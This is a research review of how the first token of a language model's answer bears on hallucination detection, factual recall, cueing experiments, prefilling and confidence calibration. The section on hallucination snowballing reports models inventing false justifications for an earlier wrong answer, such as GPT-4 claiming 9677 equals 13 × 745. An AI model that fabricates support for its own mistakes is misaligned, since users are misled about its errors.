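Unlike the sum over correct forms, entropy can be calculated without the answer key. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used a collection of longer responses, including summaries and answers based on supplied documents, in which annotators had marked the hallucinated passages. They recomputed the token probabilities for four older models, three from the Llama 2 family and one from Mistral, and used AUROC to measure how well entropy separated hallucinated tokens from the rest. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated token has higher entropy than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

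AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of a hallucinated passage but barely above 0.5 for later tokens. Once an invented name has begun, its remaining tokens follow from the first and look as predictable as ordinary text. A typical passage ran to six to eight tokens, so a detector that averages over the whole passage would dilute the signal. The strength of the first-token signal varied greatly between responses, and its position depends on where the annotators decided that each error began.

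In closed-book questions, uncertainty at the start of the answer helps predict whether the answer is right. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, measuring entropy at the first token with content and skipping any opening such as "Answer:". This entropy predicted whether the answer was right with a mean AUROC of 0.820. Sampling ten more answers and checking whether they agreed in meaning scored 0.793 and required about eleven times as much generation. The difference was statistically significant in only three of six comparisons, so Gabriel and Wang describe first-token entropy as matching the sampling method. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) also found that first-token entropy predicts errors in all 16 models tested.

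However, entropy doesn't distinguish uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about the answer. A model that splits its probability equally between "Saint" and "St" has the same entropy as one that splits it equally between two different buildings. Entropy is also low when a model puts nearly all its probability on a wrong token, so it can't be used to detect such errors. Gabriel and Wang acknowledge this second limitation, which matters more as probability becomes more concentrated on one token.

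Entropy is also a poor guide to where the commitment step falls in a longer answer. Yeom and colleagues asked the 9B Qwen model for full sentences and located the start of the answer by hand in 500 responses. The token with the highest entropy was the commitment step in only 20% of them, and within one position of it in 32%. A sentence can contain several decisions. In one response, entropy rose where the model selected Britain and again where it selected the name Nicola.

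### Missing knowledge and failed recall

Whether a different opening could correct a wrong answer depends partly on whether the model has learned the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) examined whether 13 models had learned 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It relied on sampled answers, so it could include commercial models whose internal states are inaccessible.

1. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and asked it to continue the text or answer a question. The fact counted as encoded if most of the model's responses to either task were right.
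2. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction: where Oasis played its first show, for example, and which band first played at that club. The model had to get most responses right on all four.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models at the time, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without a reasoning trace and 11% to 12% with one. The gap between storage and recall was largest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited, but directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones.

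The recall test is stricter than the encoding test, requiring four successes instead of one, which would by itself produce some gap. This does not explain the whole gap, because on questions in the original direction, GPT-5 still recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded.

With reasoning turned on, reasoning models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of those they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues infer that reasoning mainly helps models retrieve facts they have already stored. The tests without reasoning asked for the answer alone, so an answer-first format that prevents reasoning may also keep a model from recalling facts it has learned. But the tests compared a whole reasoning trace with none, so they cannot isolate the effect of the first token.

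A model can know an answer even when its first-token probability is low. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model "perfectly knows an answer" by an internal measure but is unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling. Checking whether the first-token probability is above or below 0.2 therefore cannot prove whether the model has the knowledge.

### From a signal to a cause

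A measurement at the first token can detect a sign of error without showing that a different token would have prevented the error. Some of the information that predicts whether an answer will be right exists before the model writes anything. Yeom and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be right, using the internal states of instruction-tuned Qwen models just before the first token of the answer. The classifiers' AUROC was 0.64 for the smallest model and 0.84 for the 9B model. Waiting until the model had produced one token raised the AUROC by only 0.005 on average. High entropy at the first token may be a symptom of weak recall that would also affect later tokens.

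Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in a paper also titled *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested for a cause by intervening on eight small models. For questions on which a model had failed to favour the right first token, they adjusted the model's final internal state to give that token the support typical of its successful answers. The right token then came first in 83% to 92% of these failures, but the whole answer was correct in only 30% to 38%.

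## Experiments that supply the start of a factual answer

To test more directly whether the first token causes an error, researchers can write the correct first token into the response and let the model continue. Sok and colleagues call this first-token cueing. In the Saint Basil's example, the cued response would begin with "Saint" instead of "Mos". The method can't improve a deployed system because the cue comes from the answer key, but it shows how many wrong answers the correct first token would have fixed.

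### Supplying one correct token

Sok and colleagues tested 16 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. The closed-book questions came from three English collections (TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions) and from MKQA, a set of the same questions in many languages, of which the team used seven. The prompt asked for the exact answer without explanation. Both conditions used greedy decoding, so they differed only in the cue. The main results exclude questions with single-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer.

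The table shows the English results for the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Model | Wrong answers without the cue | Wrong answers the cue corrected | Right answers the cue broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 10,875 of 11,593 | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 3,856 of 11,593 | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 8,160 of 12,253 | 44.2% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 3,058 of 12,253 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
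| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 10,554 of 12,411 | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 4,006 of 12,411 | 44.5% | 4.8% |

Across all 16 models, the one-token cue corrected 22% to 49% of wrong answers, and at least 40% in all but the three least accurate models. Beyond the smallest sizes, larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of them. The cue also made some right answers wrong, probably in part because it follows the answer key's wording, which may differ from the correct wording the model was about to use.

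Another language model graded the answers, and it might have favoured responses that began with the expected token. But when one of the researchers checked 200 of its verdicts, it had accepted no wrong cued responses and had rejected nine correct ones. Every model also showed a gain under exact matching.

On MKQA, every model improved in every language, but the gains varied widely. The 72B Qwen model gained 18.3 percentage points in English and 3.7 in Russian. Sok and colleagues attribute the small Russian gains to the way tokenizers split Cyrillic text. Depending on the model family, 56% to 88% of the Russian answers begin with a one-letter token, which narrows the answer much less than a typical English first token does.

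The model's probabilities help predict which errors the cue will correct. First-token entropy predicted whether an uncued answer was right with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.83, depending on the model. In the 8B Llama model, it predicted this nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer, and much better than entropy at the second or third token. Sok and colleagues also measured where the correct first token ranked among all the tokens the model could have chosen.

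| Rank of the correct first token | Share of errors | Errors the cue corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| 2 to 5 | 21.6% | 65.5% |
| 6 to 50 | 30.0% | 50.7% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 27.4% | 37.5% |
| Below 1,000 | 13.6% | 30.3% |

The cue worked best when the correct token had ranked just below the model's top choice. In the first row, the model had already chosen the correct token, so the cue added nothing. Even when the correct token ranked below a thousand others, supplying it corrected almost a third of the errors. Either the model had stored some of these facts but given them almost no probability, or the token revealed enough for a good guess.

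### Random, wrong and neutral openings

Prefilling a token does not help by itself. When Sok and colleagues replaced the correct token with a random one from the vocabulary, accuracy fell for all 16 models on all three English collections, by 22.7 points on average.

A random first token may lead to a wrong answer just because it is nonsense, so the researchers also tested a plausible wrong token with two Llama models. They supplied the most probable first token other than the correct one and let the model continue. On the same TriviaQA questions, the 8B model's accuracy was 66.3% with no token supplied, 51.7% with the wrong token and 86.1% with the correct one. Across both models and all three datasets, the wrong token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points and the correct one raised it by 9 to 23.

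If a model's first choice was already wrong, this control repeats that choice. The loss therefore comes from questions the model would have started correctly, so a wrong first token can prevent a model from giving an answer it would otherwise have given. The model still sometimes names the right person or place later in the response.

The third control was the phrase "Given the question, my answer is:", which reveals nothing about the answer. It changed the 8B Llama model's accuracy by less than one point on each collection. But the prompt had already told the model to answer directly, so the experiment did not test what happens when the phrase cuts off an explanation that the model would have written first.

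### How much the cue gives away

The correct first token is also a hint. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris without remembering the answer. Sok and colleagues therefore examined whether the models were recalling answers or guessing from the hint.

The first analysis covered each model's likely first tokens, defined as the most probable ones that together hold 95% of the probability. In about two-fifths of the errors by the 8B and 70B Llama models, this set contained a token that could start the correct answer, and the cue corrected about half of these errors. In these cases, the cue mostly selected among tokens that were already likely.

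In the other three-fifths of the errors, no token in the set could start the correct answer. The cue still corrected 40% of these errors for the 8B model and 45% for the 70B model. When the models instead completed every token in the set, at least one completion was right for only 25% and 23% of the errors, respectively. It is most plausible in this group that the models guessed the answer from the cue.

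On questions whose correct start was not among the model's own options, including those it answered correctly without a cue, the cue helped most when its first token was shared by 2 to 20 answers in the collection. Accuracy was 10 to 16 points higher with the cue than with the model's own options for these tokens, about 8 points higher for tokens belonging to only one answer, and nearly the same for tokens shared by more than 20. If guessing explained the gains, the cue should have helped most when its first token belonged to only one answer, because a shared token cannot identify the right answer without the question. The count covers only answers in the collection, so it is a rough measure of how many plausible answers a token leaves open.

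The most careful test crossed the cues between questions. It used the 8B and 70B Llama models, a 7B Qwen model and a 12B Gemma model, and worked as follows:

1. Sok and colleagues took questions for which the correct start lay outside the model's own options. They paired questions from the same collection that called for the same type of answer, such as a person, a place or a date.
2. They chose pairs in which the model gave the two questions' first tokens similar probabilities. In the main results, one token was at most 2.7 times as probable as the other.
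3. Each question received its own correct token in one run and its partner's token in another. Every token thus served as a correct cue for one question and a wrong cue for the other. This cancels out the effect of tokens such as "Leon", which tends to lead to "Leonardo" whatever the question is.
4. They compared the average entropy of the two continuations, counting lower entropy as higher confidence.

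Gemma continued more confidently from the correct start (such as "P" for Paris) than from the wrong one ("L" for London) on 60% of questions, Qwen on 64%, the 70B Llama model on 65% and the 8B one on 67%. If the cue conveyed only a few letters, the models should have been equally confident from either start, and these figures would be close to 50%. Each model was tested on 1,485 to 2,845 questions, so chance cannot explain the difference. The models therefore had some information linking the question to the correct answer, beyond the answer's type and the initial probability of its first token.

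The preference is modest, though, and on at least a third of the questions the model was more confident after the wrong token. The models also abandoned their original answers about equally often with the correct token (60% to 83% of the time) and the wrong one (63% to 89%). Choosing between the two tokens by confidence still raised the 8B Llama model's exact-match accuracy to 25.3%, compared with 15.3% without a supplied token and 30.1% with the correct token every time. Choosing at random would have given about 15%, because the wrong token almost never led to a right answer.

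A deployed system would have to find the correct start without an answer key. To test whether the model's confidence could identify it, Sok and colleagues had the 8B Llama model generate 36 answers per question, each starting with a different letter or digit. At least one was right on 64% of questions, compared with 50% for greedy decoding. But picking the answer with the highest total probability scored only 52%, slightly less than the 53% for beam search, a standard method that tracks several partial answers at once.

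When greedy decoding began with the wrong character, the model was more confident in the continuation from the right character than in the median of the other 35 continuations on 83% of questions, but more confident in it than in the continuation from its original choice on only 40%. Sok and colleagues conclude that choosing a better start will need evidence from outside the model, such as a search result.

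### Comparison with sampled reasoning

Having a model reason about a question is another way to check whether it had stored a fact, without giving it a hint. Sok and colleagues had each model reason about each question 16 times, with random sampling, and counted an error as recoverable if any attempt reached the right answer. This test builds on the finding by Calderon and colleagues that reasoning mainly recovers facts a model has stored.

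The two methods largely corrected the same errors. For the 8B Llama model, reasoning corrected 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. The cue corrected about 60% of the errors that reasoning corrected, but only 27% to 34% of the others. This overlap supports the view that many of these errors are failures of recall.

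However, sixteen attempts also give the model sixteen chances to guess, and the scoring uses the answer key to pick which attempt counts. In the Gemma family, a single reasoning attempt with greedy decoding scored well below cueing. The comparison therefore shows that the model can often produce the right answer, but does not reliably find it in one round of reasoning.

### A correct first token and a wrong answer

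Ruscio and Thompson's readout-editing study seems less encouraging, because most complete answers stayed wrong even though the right first token usually came first.

The edit moved the model's final internal state in the direction associated with the right token, until that token had as much support as it had in the model's median successful answer. Random changes of the same size produced the right token in at most 0.6% of failures.

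The edit acts after the model's last layer and only at the first step, so it can influence later text only through the token it selects. When it succeeds, it has the same effect as prefilling that token. Cueing always supplies the right token, so the two methods should be compared on complete answers. The edit recovered the complete answer in 30.5% to 38.0% of failures, and cueing did so in 22% to 49%.

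Both studies tested the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Cueing corrected 48.6% of the Llama model's errors, and the edit led to a right answer in 35.1% of its failures. For the Qwen model, the figures were 42.4% and 31.2%. Ruscio and Thompson's 500 questions were harder for both models. Without help, the Llama model answered 19% of them correctly, compared with 52% of the questions in the cueing study, and the Qwen model answered 14%, compared with 36%. Ruscio and Thompson also define failure differently, counting one whenever the first token of the preferred answer does not rank first among tokens containing a letter or digit, even if the model goes on to give another accepted name.

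Their counts also show that a model's accuracy after freely choosing the expected first token is a misleading guide to its accuracy when that token is forced. When the eight unedited models produced the token themselves, 76% to 88% of their answers were right. Models tend to choose it when they can recall the whole answer, so the remaining questions, where it has to be forced, include many whose full answer they cannot recall.

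This fits the earlier finding by Yeom and colleagues that about 80% of commitment failures begin with an acceptable token. A correct start can still lead to the wrong person or place, and cueing cannot fix an error that comes later. Even when the cue supplied the whole answer, as with the single-token answers that Sok and colleagues left out of their main results, accuracy reached only 86% to 93%. For example, the 8B Llama model extended "Colorado" to "Colorado River" and "Cow" to "Cowpox".

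Sok and colleagues' 7.4% and Yeom and colleagues' 80% are not directly comparable. The 7.4% is the share of errors that already had the correct first token, while the 80% is a share of commitment failures, which are a minority of errors. Yeom and colleagues also accept the first token of any valid name, including tokens that other answers share, while Sok and colleagues count only the first token of the preferred name.

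Ruscio and Thompson also found that small changes to the prompt can determine whether a model recalls a fact. For 18 to 45 questions per model, one layout (such as "Q:" instead of "Question:") produced the right answer while another failed. When the model's internal state from the successful prompt was copied into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the network, the model ranked the right first token highest in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying a state from a different question had this effect in at most 12%. The state from the successful prompt therefore contained information specific to the fact, which the failing layout had not brought out strongly enough.

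(An earlier version of the study reported that the edit almost never worked in one Qwen model. Ruscio and Thompson traced distorted measurements to a processing step they had applied twice, and also revised their prompts. In the corrected version, the edit produced the right first token in about 90% of that model's failures.)

### Hallucination snowballing

Interest in early commitment goes back to *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which tested two older models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. In one set, the models had to decide whether a number was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. In the other two, they had to decide whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities, and the correct answer was always no.

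The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 98% of ChatGPT's replies and 96% of GPT-4's. When that answer was wrong, the models went on to give an explanation that supported it. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 was not a factor of 9677. Zhang and colleagues used the term "snowballed hallucinations" for false claims that a model makes to support an earlier mistake but can identify as false when asked about them separately.

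| Question | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claim recognised | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claim recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number | 339 of 500 | 37% | 374 of 500 | 93% |
| Senator | 153 of 500 | 64% | 435 of 500 | 74% |
| Flights | 410 of 500 | 97% | 442 of 500 | 94% |

Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 66% of its false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. (Zhang and colleagues give 67% for ChatGPT because they list its senator result as 68.6%, but their counts, 98 out of 153, give 64.1%.) The correct reply to the checking questions was typically "No", so a tendency to say "No" could inflate recognition. This might have happened with the prime number questions, where GPT-4's original mistake was also "No", but it does not explain the senator and flight results well, because the original mistake there was "Yes".

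Zhang and colleagues did not force or replace the first word, so their experiment does not isolate its effect. Only the senator questions test factual recall. The other two sets of questions require several calculations in sequence, which a model may be unable to complete before its first token. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced the average error rate to 9.4% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4. When GPT-4 still made a mistake, it usually identified the false step if asked about it separately.

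Later studies have tested parts of this account on newer models. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected wrong answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and kept only those that the same model contradicted when questioned separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City but give a different birthplace when asked where she was born. They then placed each answer in the model's turn and let the model continue from there.

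The models withdrew between 1.5% and 26% of these wrong answers, depending on the model and question set. On one question set, the Llama model stopped right after the answer about 74% of the time, neither withdrawing it nor inventing support for it.

Yang and Jia also shifted the models' internal state at the last token of the answer in a direction associated with wrong answers. The models then withdrew over 70% of all answers, including right ones. Shifting the state in the opposite direction nearly eliminated withdrawals. This suggests that a model keeps a wrong answer when its internal state represents that answer as correct, even if the model has stored facts that contradict the answer. The study excluded reasoning models because they often correct themselves while working.

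Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in longer factual answers, using Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off. A claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one in the 0.6B model, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8B model. Chakrabarti concludes that mistakes snowball faster in bigger models, but part of the increase in this ratio comes from the larger model's lower error rate after a true claim, which was 29%, compared with 74% for the smaller model. Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives an error rate after a false claim of about 80% in the smaller model and 50% in the larger one, so the larger model was more accurate in both cases.

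Some topics are harder than others, which could also make errors cluster. Chakrabarti found the same pattern within answers that mixed true and false claims, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out. In a more direct test, a stronger model guided the choice of tokens after the first false claim, and the share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. This shows that later errors were avoidable. But the stronger model may have contributed its own knowledge, so the reduction doesn't measure how many later errors the first one caused.

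The effect of a forced opening on factual recall thus depends mainly on what information it contains about the answer. A correct token can help the model complete an answer it has partly recalled, and a wrong one can keep it from an answer it would otherwise have given. An opening brace or "The answer is" contains no such information, so it can harm recall only by preventing the model from writing something else first.

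## Experiments on confidence when the answer is forced early

An opening that carries no information about the answer can still change the model's measured confidence. This is clearest in multiple-choice tests, where software often takes the highest probability among the option letters at the first output token as the model's confidence.

### Multiple-choice letters and the first token

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* notes that chat models usually open with a word such as "Certainly" or "Sure" rather than an answer letter, and Cappelletti and colleagues found that two Gemma models always began with "The". Suppose a model would write "The correct answer is C", and its first-token probabilities are 0.97 for "The", 0.015 for "A" and 0.010 for "C". The software compares only the letters, so it records A. A neutral prefill supplies the words that lead up to the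 letter, so that the letter comes next.

Cappelletti and colleagues tested eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on fourteen multiple-choice datasets. In one condition, they scored the answer letters at the first token of the reply. In the other, they began the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and scored the letters at the next token. This prefill raised every model's average accuracy, with gains from 1.8 points (Ministral-8B) to 25.9 points (Gemma-2-9B).

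An instruction in the prompt sometimes raised accuracy nearly as much as the prefill did. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, telling Gemma-2-9B to answer only with an option raised its accuracy from 33.9% to 70.2%, and the prefill raised it to 72.1%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction added 0.6 points and the prefill added 5.3.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU and on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Adaptive calibration error is like expected calibration error, except that each bin holds the same number of predictions and the error is computed over the probabilities of all the options, not just the top one.

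| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU, no prefill | MMLU, prefill | OpenBookQA, no prefill | OpenBookQA, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, comparing letters only | 63.1% | 68.4% | 71.2% | 84.8% |
| Most probable token is a valid letter | 9.5% | 99.3% | 20.4% | 99.8% |
| Adaptive calibration error | 0.206 | 0.129 | 0.444 | 0.252 |
| Brier score | 0.234 | 0.187 | 0.475 | 0.455 |

With the prefill, adaptive calibration error fell in all sixteen model-dataset pairs reported in the paper's main calibration results, and the Brier score fell in fourteen. On OpenBookQA, Llama's squared error fell only slightly, even though its accuracy rose by 13.6 points.

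### Better calibrated or better measured

The drop from 0.206 to 0.129 may reflect a better measurement of the same model's confidence rather than an improvement in its calibration. Without the prefill, Llama's most probable first token was an answer letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions. On the rest, the software compared the probabilities of answer letters that the model was unlikely to write next.

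The accuracy results support this interpretation. Cappelletti and colleagues also let the models answer freely and had a larger Llama model identify which option each response chose. Accuracy was about the same as with the prefill, except on two collections that needed more reasoning, where free answers did better. The prefill seems mostly to have recovered answers the models would have given anyway. The study compared free and prefilled answers only on accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the prefill changed the models' calibration. Testing that would require a measure of confidence in the free answers, such as how often repeated responses agree.

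Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, changed only where they read the probabilities. Their prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would answer that question correctly after seeing only a short note about the passage, and permitted the answers 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Qwen3 models usually started by answering the quoted question. In one case, the letter "A" had a probability of almost 1, and the five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². The software still rescaled those five probabilities into a forecast.

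To check the forecasts, the researchers had the same model answer each question from the note alone. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the forecasts predicted whether that answer was right with an AUROC of 0.493, no better than chance. Prefilling "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUROC to 0.615, with the same options and rescaling. The prefill made the model's forecast readable, but the forecast was weak. Its Brier score improved from 0.475 to 0.254, still slightly worse than the 0.250 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored.

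A prefill may also fail to make a model answer early. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42 (2026)*, a study of how models choose numbers, Mistral-7B-Instruct's probability of giving a valid whole number was below 0.0001 even after a prefill.

When the first token is only an opening word, its probability is a poor guide to the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration (2026)* tested an instruction-tuned Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters on school maths problems. The model gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth most likely about 0.0000003, but its accuracy was nearly the same whichever of the twenty the researchers forced it to start with.

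### What rescaling hides

Scoring only the permitted options rescales reported confidence just as masking does. In the earlier Olympics example, the mask turned probabilities of 0.18 for "Paris" and 0.12 for "Lyon" into 0.60 and 0.40, but very different original distributions can produce the same two values.

| "Paris" | "Lyon" | All other tokens | "Paris" after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
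| 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.0018 | 0.0012 | 0.997 | 0.60 |

The 0.60 means only that, if the reply must begin with one of these cities, the model is 1.5 times as likely to write "Paris" as "Lyon". It doesn't imply that the model is 60% sure of Paris or that 60% of such answers are right, though a user who sees only this number may conclude either. The number is the same whether the removed openings led to "I don't know" or to a recollection that ends in Paris, so a user who accepts any answer above 0.5 would accept this one in all three rows.

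Rescaling can change which of two questions appears to have the more certain answer, although it cannot change which city ranks first for a single question. Suppose the top two answers to another question have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40. Rescaling raises the first to 0.50 / 0.90, or about 0.56. That answer looked much more certain than Paris before rescaling (0.50 against 0.18) but looks less certain afterwards (0.56 against 0.60).

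Rescaling sometimes ranks answers better than the raw probabilities do. Guo and colleagues examined a software library that shows a model its own answer and measures confidence by the probability of the word "True". On 500 TriviaQA questions, three Qwen3 models were usually more likely to reply with a label such as "(A)", and "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 0.00000005. The raw probability of "True" predicted correct answers with an average AUROC of 0.473. Rescaling "True" against "False" raised this to 0.860, almost as high as the 0.868 from scoring the labels after a prefill. In the reader forecasts, however, rescaling a similarly tiny feasible mass did not produce useful scores. A low feasible mass is therefore a reason to test the scores against known answers before relying on them.

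### Forecasts without reasoning

Developers who cannot see token probabilities often ask the model to state its confidence. This stated confidence tends to be high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models (2026)*, models stated an average confidence of 88% in their preferred answers.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested how much stated confidence depends on reasoning in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They used a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. Normally the model reasons, then gives an answer and a probability that the answer is correct. In the forced condition, a prefill opened and immediately closed the reasoning section, then opened the answer field. They ran each condition ten times per question, on 302 test questions and two sets of Al Jazeera questions that differed from the training data.

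| Question set | Rank correlation between forced and reasoned confidence | Forced answer matches the most common reasoned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 0.90 | 67% |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 0.87 | 64% |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 0.78 | 56% |

A high rank correlation means that the same questions received high confidence in both conditions. Rank correlation cannot detect a uniform rise in confidence, but Sarfati and colleagues also found that average confidence per question was nearly identical, with no systematic shift.

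Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the test set and by less on the other two. If average confidence is the same without reasoning, forcing the answer increases overconfidence, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, by about 1.9 points on the test set. Calibration error could change by a different amount, because it depends on where along the confidence scale the extra errors fall. The added overconfidence is small compared with that of a related 8B model, which stated about 50% confidence and got about 37% of answers right even with reasoning.

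The 67% match is also hard to interpret alone, because two reasoned attempts at the same question can disagree. In the 8B model, the most common answer made up 66% of reasoned attempts at the lowest sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and a smaller share at higher temperatures. Some of the mismatch in the 32B model may be the same ordinary variation. When the 32B model's forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it on only 4% of questions and led to the same wrong answer on 72%.

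These questions may be unusually well suited to forced answers. Most test prompts included news articles, so the model could often read the evidence instead of recalling it. The 8B model got 86% to 94% of questions right when the articles mentioned the answer, and about 30% when they didn't. Reasoning can't help a forecast much if neither the articles nor the training data point to the outcome. It can help more when a model has stored a fact but fails to recall it directly, as Calderon and colleagues found. The gain of 1.9 points is therefore a poor estimate of what reasoning adds on closed-book questions.

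### Confidence and commitment

The forecasting results leave open what a stated confidence measures. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared it with two outcomes: whether the answer was right, and whether the model would stand by it. After a calibration phase on separate questions, the experiment had three steps:

1. The model answered a question. Non-reasoning models had to reply with nothing but the chosen option, while reasoning models could write a trace first.
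2. A separate prompt showed the model its answer and asked how likely it was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Non-reasoning models also gave a number from 0 to 100.
3. Another prompt asked the model either to commit to the answer, which would then go to a fictitious user, or to abstain. Nothing in the first two steps mentioned this choice.

The four non-reasoning models were Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B with reasoning off. The four reasoning models were Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3 235B with reasoning on.

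Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well confidence predicted abstention and how well it predicted correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format, the AUROC for abstention was higher by 0.16 on average. For the probability of the chosen option in non-reasoning models, the average difference was only 0.015. This probability also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

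The gap could arise even if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, because confidence will predict abstention very well if a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. For the ten-step scale, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49). If the remainder had been further evidence about the answer, it should have predicted both.

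This argument assumes that option probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about its answer. That is plausible for the non-reasoning models but less so for reasoning models, whose stated confidence predicted correctness better than their option probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

Kumaran also trained classifiers on the internal state of Gemma 4. From the state just after the model's answer, before any mention of abstaining, they predicted the later decision whether to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94 and the answer's correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. From the state at the end of the question, the AUROC for the decision was only 0.68. Kumaran concludes that the readiness to commit emerges largely after the model has answered. But the earlier measurement also came before the list of options, so reading the options may account for some of the increase.

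*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) showed in an earlier experiment that a model's internal confidence affects whether it abstains. Shifting Gemma 3's internal state towards high confidence made it abstain less, and shifting it towards low confidence made it abstain more.

The gap between commitment and correctness does not seem to come from forcing an immediate answer, because Kumaran found a gap of similar size in models that reasoned first. However, a prefilled answer can still raise confidence because the model treats it as its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* measured this effect by placing each of the four options to an MMLU question in either the model's turn or the user's, then asking the model how likely that option was to be correct.

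Six instruction-tuned models gave the same options more confidence when they appeared in the model's own turn than in the user's turn. Confidence rose by an average of 15.8 percentage points when measured by the probability of "true", 18.1 points when the model stated a percentage and 26.8 points when it chose from a scale of words. Three of the four options were wrong each time, so the increase could not reflect better answers. Calibration error was lower for all six models when the option came from the user, which suggests that moving an answer to the user's turn before asking about it could reduce the error.

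### Confidence before and after reasoning

When a model states its confidence also matters. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, distinguish two quantities. Before reasoning, a model can estimate only how likely it is to solve the question $x$:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid x).$$

After writing a reasoning trace $r$ and an answer $a$, it can estimate whether that particular answer is right:

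$$P(\text{correct} \mid x, r, a).$$

Suppose a model attempts the same question ten times and gets it right six times. Before each attempt, the best estimate of the probability of a correct answer is 0.6, which gives a Brier score of 0.24. After each attempt, an ideal judge could assign 1 to the six right answers and 0 to the four wrong ones, which gives a Brier score of 0. The average confidence is 0.6 in both cases. A model's confidence can therefore rise from 60% before reasoning to 90% afterwards without contradiction, because the reasoning may have produced good evidence for that answer.

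Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state two confidence estimates. They rewarded the models for matching the first estimate to the share of sampled attempts that were right, and the second to whether the current attempt was right. On maths problems similar to the training data, the 7B model's second estimate had an expected calibration error of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best single-estimate method.

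For the 30B model, stating confidence only before reasoning gave almost the same calibration error as CALIBER (0.023 against 0.022). But its AUROC was 0.508, compared with 0.797 for CALIBER, so its confidence scores barely separated the questions the model got right from those it got wrong.

The researchers then swapped the two training targets. On three question sets unlike the training data, the swapped version had a higher calibration error at both model sizes. On TriviaQA, for example, the 30B model's error was 0.256 with the targets swapped and 0.111 with them matched. On the maths problems, swapping slightly lowered the 7B model's error. The swapped version also had a different warm-up stage, so the targets may not account for the whole difference.

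Matching the targets did not fix overconfidence on hard factual questions. On SimpleQA, where both models got about 5% right, calibration error was still 0.296 for the 7B model and 0.399 for the 30B model.

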